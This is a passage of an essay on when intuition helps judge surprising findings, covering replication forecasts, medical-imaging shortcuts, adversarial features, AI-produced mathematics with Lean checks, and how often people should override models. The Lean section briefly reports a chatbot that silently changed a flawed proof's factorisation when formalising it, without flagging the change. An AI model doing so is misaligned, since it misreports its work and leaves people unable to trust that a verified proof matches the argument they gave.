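### The illusion of explanatory depth

Stories like these feel convincing partly because people overestimate how well they understand causes. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After the participants wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

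General overconfidence can't fully explain the drop, which was much smaller, or didn't occur, when people rated their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of procedures such as baking biscuits, or of the plots of films. Most people know roughly whether they can name a capital, but a vague picture of how a zip works feels like an explanation until they try to write it down. The experiments cast doubt on one reason for accepting a claim, the feeling of being able to see why it would be true. They don't show that people's beliefs about devices are false, since a person can be right that a zip works without knowing how. A credit officer who says she can see why a pattern predicts default could test that feeling by writing out each step from the feature to the missed payment.

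### How much common sense do people share?

An appeal to common sense also assumes that other people would make the same judgement. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) tested this assumption with 4,407 claims and 2,046 people. Each person read 50 randomly chosen claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each claim had about 23 raters on average.

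The two answers give each person two scores. Consensus is how often she agrees with the majority, and awareness is how often she correctly predicts what the majority thinks. Her "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of the two. Someone who agrees with the majority on 80% of claims and predicts it correctly on 70% would score √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 75%. The score measures only agreement, so a population that shared false beliefs would score very high.

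*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) gives two examples from the same ratings. Of those who saw the claim "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed, and all of them expected most others to agree. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Two of those 21 picked at random would have given the same answer 49% of the time, slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin.

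People agreed most on plain factual statements about the physical world, according to *Commonsensicality*, a summary by CSSLab, the laboratory where Whiting and Watts work. Whiting told Penn Today, their university's news site, that age, education and political leaning made little difference to how commonsensical a person was. People who were better at understanding what others were thinking scored higher.

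Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all held the same set of beliefs. Most such groups had either few members or few claims in common, and the number of shared claims fell as groups grew. Some of that decline is inevitable, because adding a person to a group can never lengthen the list of claims that everyone in it accepts. The group result is also less direct than the individual scores, because nobody rated all 4,407 claims and the researchers trained a model to predict the missing answers.

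These results fit the earlier cases fairly well. Almost everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf, which is a fact about the physical world. A claim about what sort of person repays a loan is more like the saying about success. One loan officer might find it obvious while her colleague finds it absurd, and each might assume that everyone else agrees with her.

### Guessing which findings will hold up

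The best evidence in favour of intuition comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published study to see whether they get the same result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. With each paper counted once, 49.3% of the replications found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Researchers can therefore use published findings for something close to the test needed for Selbst and Barocas's argument.

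Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 findings, of which 14 had replicated and 13 had not. Of the participants, 123 saw only the descriptions. The other 110 also saw a Bayes factor and a verbal label for it, such as "moderate evidence". A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are if the effect is real than if it isn't.

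People who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, and those who also saw the evidence were right 67% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 52%, so intuition alone added about seven percentage points. The researchers also measured participants' ability to tell real findings from false ones separately from their tendency to say yes. Participants did lean towards yes, but *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that their success came from that ability.

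That ability was very uneven. In *Preprint*, a synopsis on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, the researchers combined both groups of participants and sorted the findings by how strongly people agreed about them.

| What people expected | Findings | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Most expected success | 10 | 9 |
| Opinion was divided | 13 | 5 |
| Most expected failure | 4 | 0 |

When most people agreed on whether a finding would replicate, they were right about 13 findings out of 14. Opinion was divided on nearly half of the findings, and for those, people's answers didn't predict the result. This fits Selbst and Barocas's claim that intuition settles the obvious cases and little else, though 27 findings is a small number and only four of them struck most people as likely to fail. The one finding that most people got wrong was the plausible claim that comparing yourself with someone widely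 liked and respected lowers your own sense of well-being, which they believed but which didn't replicate.

Expertise doesn't always make people better at judging claims. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) asked groups with more and less experience of assessing research to judge 100 claims about the pandemic, then ran 29 well-powered replications. After discussing the claims with their peers, beginners classified 69% correctly and experienced participants 61%. The two groups were almost equal on a finer measure of accuracy. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 19 of the 29 replications found a significant effect in the original direction, so saying yes to every claim would have been right about 66% of the time.

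Marcoci and colleagues also review earlier expert forecasts, whose accuracy depended heavily on the kind of claim. In four projects covering 103 published results, experts betting on the outcomes were right 73% of the time. Experts forecasting 22 tests that applied an established theory to a new setting were right only half the time. In a study of cancer research on mice, experts correctly predicted whether a replication would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases. They were too optimistic, since none of the five experiments replicated. Knowledge of a field helped most when the kind of claim was familiar, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions would suggest.

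People have done better in the largest recent project. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports success rates of 76% and 78% for two methods of collecting people's forecasts, each scored on its best-performing measure. In one method, people discuss a claim in groups and revise their estimates, and in the other they bet in a market. Both involve much more than intuition, so these rates show what people can achieve when they discuss the evidence or have something at stake.

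In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 psychology studies and tested directly whether surprising findings are less likely to be true, which none of these forecasting studies did. About 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one. Raters had also scored how surprising each original result was, and the more surprising ones replicated less often, with a correlation of about −0.24. If half the studies had been surprising and half had not, a correlation of that size would correspond to about a quarter of the surprising findings replicating, against a little under half of the others. Surprise would have been useful evidence against a finding, but most of the unsurprising findings would have failed to replicate too.

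The link may be stronger in journals than elsewhere. If editors favour striking results, a surprising claim can be published on weaker evidence than a dull one. An algorithm that searches loan records for anything that predicts default does not select patterns for being surprising, although an analyst choosing which of them to present might.

### Twyman's law

Companies test changes to their websites by showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and comparing what they do. People who run these experiments have a rule of thumb that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft for many years, has popularised it as Twyman's law, after the British media researcher Tony Twyman.

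Very large effects are rare, and mistakes are common. Suppose that out of 1,000 experiments, two raise revenue by more than 10%, while software faults falsely show a rise that large in another ten. Faults would then account for ten of the twelve results. A rise of half a percent would be far less suspicious, because many real improvements are about that size.

People can also misread a correct figure. Kohavi and his colleagues describe a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that made its results much worse. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, which someone could have taken as a reason to keep the bug. The figures rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements.

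Sometimes the surprising figure is right. In 2012 a Bing employee tried a small change to how the site displayed advertising headlines, an idea that had waited for months because nobody thought it was important. Revenue rose so sharply that it set off an automatic alarm that usually meant a fault, such as billing advertisers twice. The team found no error, and repeated tests gave the same result. The change increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

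Experienced analysts have good reason to be suspicious of surprising figures, because they have investigated many and found the cause of each. But their experience is with data errors and gives them no special insight into advertising headlines. They ranked the headline idea low before the test, and they were wrong.

### A reason to check

*Regarding the use of common sense when evaluating research claims* (2024), a statistics blog post, defends people who keep their common-sense views when a surprising study appears. In the cases it discusses, statistical errors and selective reporting explained the results more convincingly than the claims did. Such evidence doesn't force anyone to give up a well-supported belief.

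Doubting a surprising claim is reasonable when earlier experience makes it unlikely. Suppose a study produces data that are ten times more likely if its claim is true than if it is false. If the claim had an even chance of being true beforehand, its probability rises to 91%. If earlier experience gave it only a 1 in 20 chance, the same data raise it to about 34%, so it is still probably false. A doctor who knows how dangerous asthma is can reasonably ask for more evidence before believing that it protects people.

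The calculation needs a starting probability, and nobody has one for the pear scorecard. A lender might guess that the pattern has a 1 in 20 chance of being real, but the guess comes from never having thought about pears and loans together, not from having watched 19 out of 20 such patterns fail. Surprise is some evidence against a claim that contradicts long experience, and its strength depends on how good that experience is. If the claim is merely unfamiliar, surprise shows little more than that the person hasn't met it before.

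In both cases it makes sense to check, because intuition is best at noticing that something doesn't fit. Predicting what the check will find is much harder. On the Open Science Collaboration's rough figures, a reader who rejected every surprising finding would reject the quarter that were true, and if she accepted every other finding, she would believe more falsehoods than truths. Marcoci and colleagues suggest replicating findings whose reliability is uncertain and which could greatly affect policy or practice. By that standard, a dull claim should sometimes be checked before a strange one, particularly if many decisions rest on it and nobody has tested it because it sounded right.

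## How have strange machine findings been sorted into true and false?

Checking a machine's surprising finding can be as quick as playing a game to its end or as slow as working through a thousand-page proof. Several findings that startled experts have now been checked in such ways. They differ in what showed whether they were true, and in whether anyone's intuition helped.

### A move no professional would play

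In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. One of its neural networks suggested moves like those of good human players, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo used both to search through possible continuations. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Professionals avoided this so early in a game because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times. One commentator took it for a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying.

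AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. The win is weak evidence that the one move was good, since winners play bad moves too. Better evidence came around the following New Year, when a later version won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. It clearly evaluated positions better than they did, and they later studied and copied many of its odd moves.

But a program that plays common positions well may still play rare ones badly. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also rated as extremely unlikely, and the program then played badly. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat another top program in 14 games out of 15 by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. He said that a human would have spotted the danger easily. Ordinary intuition would therefore have been right about Pelrine's trap, even though professional intuition had been wrong about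 move 37.

### Sex from the back of the eye

Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina every day, but they couldn't tell from one whether the patient was a man or a woman. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs from more than 280,000 patients, mainly to look for signs of heart disease. The network could also predict sex with an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Doctors had no theory about whether the retina should reveal sex, so the finding was nonintuitive in the strict sense.

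It was also easy to check, because the answer is in each patient's record. The researchers tested the network on about 13,000 patients it had not learned from. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained a different model and tried it on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. Its accuracy fell from about 87% to 79%, still far above guessing. The model did noticeably worse when the patient had damage to the fovea, the centre of the retina, so part of the signal probably lies there. The tests confirmed that the pattern is real, although nobody could explain it well at the time.

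### Race from an X-ray

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the result held at hospitals whose images the networks had not trained on. Radiologists can't see race in a chest X-ray. The researchers mostly failed to find an explanation. Body mass index, a reasonable candidate, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61. The networks even beat chance on images that the researchers had filtered until experts no longer recognised them as X-rays.

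In 2024, William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays influenced the networks' predictions. The networks were therefore probably picking up differences in how staff had imaged the patients, as well as any differences in the patients' bodies.

The accuracy is worrying. If doctors at one hospital have missed more disease in Black patients than in white ones, its records wrongly list many sick Black patients as healthy, and a model that learns from those records could give Black patients lower risk scores. A radiologist reviewing the model's work would have no reason to object, because she can't see in the image what the model used. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that models which encoded patients' race, sex or age more strongly tended to have error rates that differed more between groups, and that a correction which worked at one hospital often failed at another.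 Comparing predictions with records confirmed that the pattern exists, but couldn't show whether a hospital should let a model use it.

### Pain that the standard grade misses

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale developed in 1957 from studies of British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers looked for the cause outside the knee, for example in stress.

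Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on the same kind of X-ray, but to predict the pain each patient reported rather than the grade a radiologist would give. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's score accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported pain 10 points worse on a 100-point scale, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same network score.

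The researchers measured this on patients they had kept out of training. The result is good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out, and that doctors had been too quick to look for causes outside the knee. It doesn't identify which features carry that information or prove that operating on them would relieve the pain. Gichoya's later result complicates the finding, because a network that can detect race in an X-ray could predict more pain for Black patients without having found anything painful in their knees. To rule that out, researchers need to check that the score tracks pain among patients of the same race.

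### Models that recognised the hospital

People were surprised by how some neural networks detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, not that they could do it, since radiologists do the same. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

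The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Its clues included the small metal markers that technicians use to show left and right. A pneumonia model can use such clues to score well when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 340 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A model that ignores the lungs and gives every patient at the first hospital the same higher score has an AUC of 0.79 on the pooled images. Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. In Zech's real data, ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861.

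A lower score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because different patients or equipment may make the task harder. Zech and colleagues therefore varied the suspected cause, the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. When they selected training images so that the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

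During the pandemic, the same fault appeared in models that detected COVID-19. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) rebuilt models of this kind. The models' AUC was close to 1 on held-back images and fell below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Heat maps showed that the models relied partly on text, markers and the edges of the picture, and moving a marker from one X-ray to another changed the predictions. The same year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used machine learning to detect or assess COVID-19 from scans and X-rays, and judged none of the models ready for use with patients.

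Testing a model at other hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't work there. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that relies on recognising those scanners will pass at all of them. DeGrave's team could see the problem in the heat maps because anyone can tell that a letter in the corner isn't part of a lung, much as people could tell that snow isn't part of a wolf.

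### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers disagree about whether image models also use real patterns that no heat map could make meaningful to a person. The dispute grew out of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them. Many researchers regarded them as faults in the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations work by changing patterns that do help predict what an image shows.

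Their definition is simple for two classes. Give each image x a label y, which is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature f turn the image into a number. Then:

usefulness = the average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = the average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) that any permitted small change δ can produce

Suppose the shape of the ears has a usefulness of 0.5, which falls only to 0.4 under the worst small change. A faint texture might also start at 0.5 but fall to −0.3, so that it points to the wrong animal. Both features predict well on ordinary photographs, but Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like the texture non-robust.

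To show that models learn such features, they ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on small photographs in ten classes.
2. They assigned each training photograph to a wrong class by a fixed rule, such as dog to frog, and altered its pixels slightly until the classifier gave the wrong answer. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the wrong class, so the picture of a dog now had the label "frog".
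4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier was right about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned what people see in its training pictures, it would have called every dog a frog and gotten almost everything wrong. So it must have learned something about frogs from pictures in which no person could see one, and whatever it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs of frogs.

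*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) highlights a companion result in which removing the non-robust features from the training images made the models harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. For images at least, this is some of the best support for Selbst and Barocas's premise that machine learning gets part of its value from patterns people wouldn't intuit. The same paper raises the questions of whether the patterns might be artifacts and whether people would want to use them even if they could see them.

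Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature can help with classification without being truly useful. In its experiments, non-robust features lost most of their usefulness under training methods that don't use labels, which one would not expect if they reflected general facts about the objects pictured. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the hidden, non-robust features are closely entangled with the visible, robust ones. A classifier for which only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on images in which only robust features were useful, so the non-robust features may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial examples exploit non-robust features but argues that others are bugs, blind spots of one particular trained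 model.

None of this undermines the 44%, but it's unclear whether the patterns come from frogs themselves or from how the collection of photographs was put together. Like Zech's held-back X-rays, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.

### Hundreds of theorems at once

Mathematics allows a stricter check than testing on new photographs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model, covering 372 problems or groups of related problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*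 (2026), several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or because the answers contradicted what experts believed.

Some of the manuscripts came with formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a formal proof as an argument reduced to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. The usual language for this is Lean. An author writes the theorem and its proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing the keyword "sorry", so anyone relying on a proof should confirm that it contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of results have a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at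 about a third.

People had to check the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 of the papers in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody had read all 722 manuscripts by then, so the true error rate may be higher than the 17 withdrawals and revisions suggest.

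The model's manuscripts were hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. An expert's impression that a paper is nonsense is normally a useful filter, because most papers that give that impression are wrong. But it may be a poor guide to a model's manuscripts, which can be both correct and unreadable.

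### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks the theorem as written in the code, which may not be the theorem people meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that a lender never loses money, and defines its profit as income minus costs using only natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that the profit is never negative, even though the lender can still lose money. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, no one had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

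The written proof may also differ from the formal one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof of the true claim that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. Lean verified the resulting proof, although the written argument was still wrong.

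Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about whether the equations of fluid motion always behave well. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Another bound has a different formula and proof in Lean. In their view, the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but gives no assurance about the paper, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI thought its models might have found two distinct proofs.

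The checker also can't test whether a true theorem answers the question people asked. In October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another prize problem, and asked five physicists to vet the work. They later released the Lean code with a validation. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced. If he is right, the claim could be misleading even if the code is perfect. A year earlier, OpenAI staff made a simpler mistake of this type when they announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of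 a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

### An answer experts did not expect

The clearest clash with expert intuition came on 24 November, when OpenAI published a claim about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method for two n × n grids takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers brought it down to about 2.37. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. OpenAI claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling n would then multiply the work by about 4.76, compared with 4 if the exponent were 2.

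Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He doubted them because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher number either. If the claim holds, his doubt, based on this lack of evidence, was better judgement than their confidence.

By early December, the formal proof in Lean had not confirmed the paper's full claim. It covers only calculations that never divide, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). The written argument also depends on a result about how many logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates. OpenAI hadn't presented this result as a discovery, but two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that it would answer a question open since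 the early 1970s. Zamir thought it might matter more than the matrix result, as Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports. The circuit result had been neither fully checked by machine nor peer reviewed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

Aaronson now assumes that any proof that comes directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, though he thinks understanding the proofs could take years. Bastounis and colleagues want the written proofs to face the same peer review as anyone else's. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Aaronson is mostly judging whether the theorems are true, while Bastounis and colleagues are asking whether the papers' arguments are sound. Aaronson is relying on a track record that is much stronger for results with a complete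 Lean proof than for those without one, as the three withdrawals suggest.

### What did the sorting

| Finding | What decided it | Verdict | What intuition did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Many games won by later versions | Part of a sound style of play | Raised a false alarm |
| Sex from the retina | Records of new patients | True | Nothing |
| Race from X-rays | Patients' own reports, at several hospitals | True, and risky to use | Nothing |
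| Knee pain beyond the standard grade | Pain reported by new patients | True as a prediction, cause unknown | Directed attention away from the knee |
| Pneumonia and COVID-19 from X-rays | Images from other hospitals | Partly a shortcut | Nothing at first, then helped to identify the cause |
| Image patterns people can't see | Unaltered photographs from the same collection | Predictive, meaning disputed | Nothing |
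| Matrix exponent of 9/4 | A proof that Lean has partly checked | Unsettled in early December 2026 | Favoured a different answer |

Intuition did not settle any of these cases. It failed worst with the X-ray models. People had hoped for a network that could find pneumonia in a picture of the lungs, so the false finding looked like an obvious success and gave them no reason to doubt it. Move 37 looked like an error but wasn't. The asthma rule remains the best example of a strange pattern that people were right to distrust.

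The expertise that helped with the X-rays was knowledge of the data. Zech's team knew that the two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, and DeGrave's team knew that the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. Both teams could work out what shortcuts a model might learn and design a test to detect them. The auditor of a lender's model could do the same, without judging whether a link with pears is plausible, by asking which branches supplied the records and whether customers there differed in other ways.

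We can't estimate from these cases how often strange findings turn out to be true. People retell them because each one ended in a triumph, an embarrassment or a good argument, while dull patterns that failed their tests seldom become well known. The October manuscripts are closer to a complete list, but they are also a selection. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

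## When a person and a model disagree, who is usually right?

New X-rays or a formal proof can settle an argument about a strange finding, but a loan officer usually has to decide before anyone can check. If she thinks an applicant will repay and the model predicts that he won't, the application may not show which of them is right. How often each is right in general largely determines which is more likely to be right when they disagree.

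### The arithmetic of disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay. The model is right with probability m and the person with probability h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong in cases where the model is wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The chance that only the model is right is m(1 − h), and the chance that only the person is right is h(1 − m). So when they disagree:

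probability that the model is right = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, then 1,000 cases divide as follows.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 630 | 270 |
| **Model wrong** | 70 | 30 |

They disagree in 340 cases. The model is right in 270 of them, or 79%, and the person in 70.

The 70 disagreements in which the officer is right are the argument for letting people override models. If she could pick out exactly those cases, she would raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. Suppose she overrides the model in 100 of the 340 disagreements and is right in 40. That takes some skill, since she would have been right in only about 21 by picking at random. But she has corrected 40 of the model's mistakes and added 60 of her own, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. To improve on the model, she has to be right in more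 than half of her overrides.

That threshold makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If sending a dangerously ill patient home is far worse than admitting a healthy one, a doctor can reasonably admit patients the model rates as safe, even if most of them turn out to be fine.

Distribution shift can make the person right more often than the model. Suppose the lender expands into a region whose borrowers differ from those in its records, and the model's accuracy drops to 60% while the officer's stays at 70%. Out of 1,000 cases, only the model is right in 180 and only the officer in 280, so she is right in about 61% of their disagreements. Disagreements also rise from 340 to 460. The lender can count them without waiting to see who repays, so a sudden rise is a useful warning, though it doesn't show whose judgement has got worse.

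### Shared mistakes and uneven confidence

In practice, the errors of a person and a model are rarely independent. The loan officer and the model use the same application, so both will be wrong about a borrower who is about to lose his job.

With the model at 90% accuracy and the officer at 70%, the model is right in 200 more of the 1,000 cases. It must also be right in 200 more of their disagreements, however their mistakes overlap. If she is right in only 20 of the 100 cases that the model gets wrong, they disagree 240 times and the model is right in 220, or 92%. If she is right in all 100, they disagree 400 times and the model is right in 300, or 75%. She therefore can't be right in more than a quarter of the disagreements. Whatever the two accuracies are, whoever is right more often overall is also right in most disagreements.

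Agreement between a person and a model is also less reassuring when they tend to make the same errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who saw an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of their own readings. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve their performance.

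Seeing a model's answer can also change what a person thinks, or at least what she is willing to do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed what judges risk by making certain decisions. A lender that wants two separate opinions should therefore ask its loan officer to record hers before she sees the model's score.

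Averages can also hide cases where the person judges better than the model. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications are unusual, say because the applicants have just moved from abroad.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 800 | 200 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 70% |
| Officer's accuracy | 65% | 90% |
| Only the model is right | 266 | 14 |
| Only the officer is right | 26 | 54 |

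Overall, the model is still right 90% of the time and the officer 70%. But if she overrides it only in the unusual cases, accuracy rises to 94%. She needs a way to recognise those cases, and her own confidence is a poor guide, as Kahneman and Klein found. The model's confidence can help if its probabilities are accurate. It will then be wrong about nearly half of the applicants it gives a 55% chance of repaying, so an officer who is right about 70% of them should prefer her own view.

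### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override. An equation predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should override that prediction. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its data may not have included any.

The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify, obviously keeps people at home, and was not accounted for in the equation. If the professor had only sounded tired on the phone, the equation would not have accounted for that either, but nobody would know how much it mattered. Meehl worried that people would treat weak clues like this as broken legs and override good predictions too often.

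His worry came from research on how well people combine information. Psychologists call it clinical prediction when a person looks over the facts about a patient and forms a judgement, and mechanical prediction when a formula combines the facts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

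Most of the other studies were probably close to ties. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one.

These comparisons suggest that m is usually at least as high as h. They don't show how well a person does when she sees the formula's answer and overrides it only for a good reason. To find that out, researchers have to study people who work with a model and can overrule it.

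### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Studies that compare human decisions with a model's are missing some of the outcomes they need. An employer never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, and a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The results depend on how researchers deal with these missing outcomes.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality. A model trained to predict job success from the answers rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

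The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms had to pay to train each new hire. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter, even though managers were free to ignore it.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager hired against the ratings. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. For example, if two green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each makes one exception, because she hires a yellow over a green. Hiring both yellows over both greens would make four exceptions, the maximum, so her exception rate is 25%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

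Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have found better workers.

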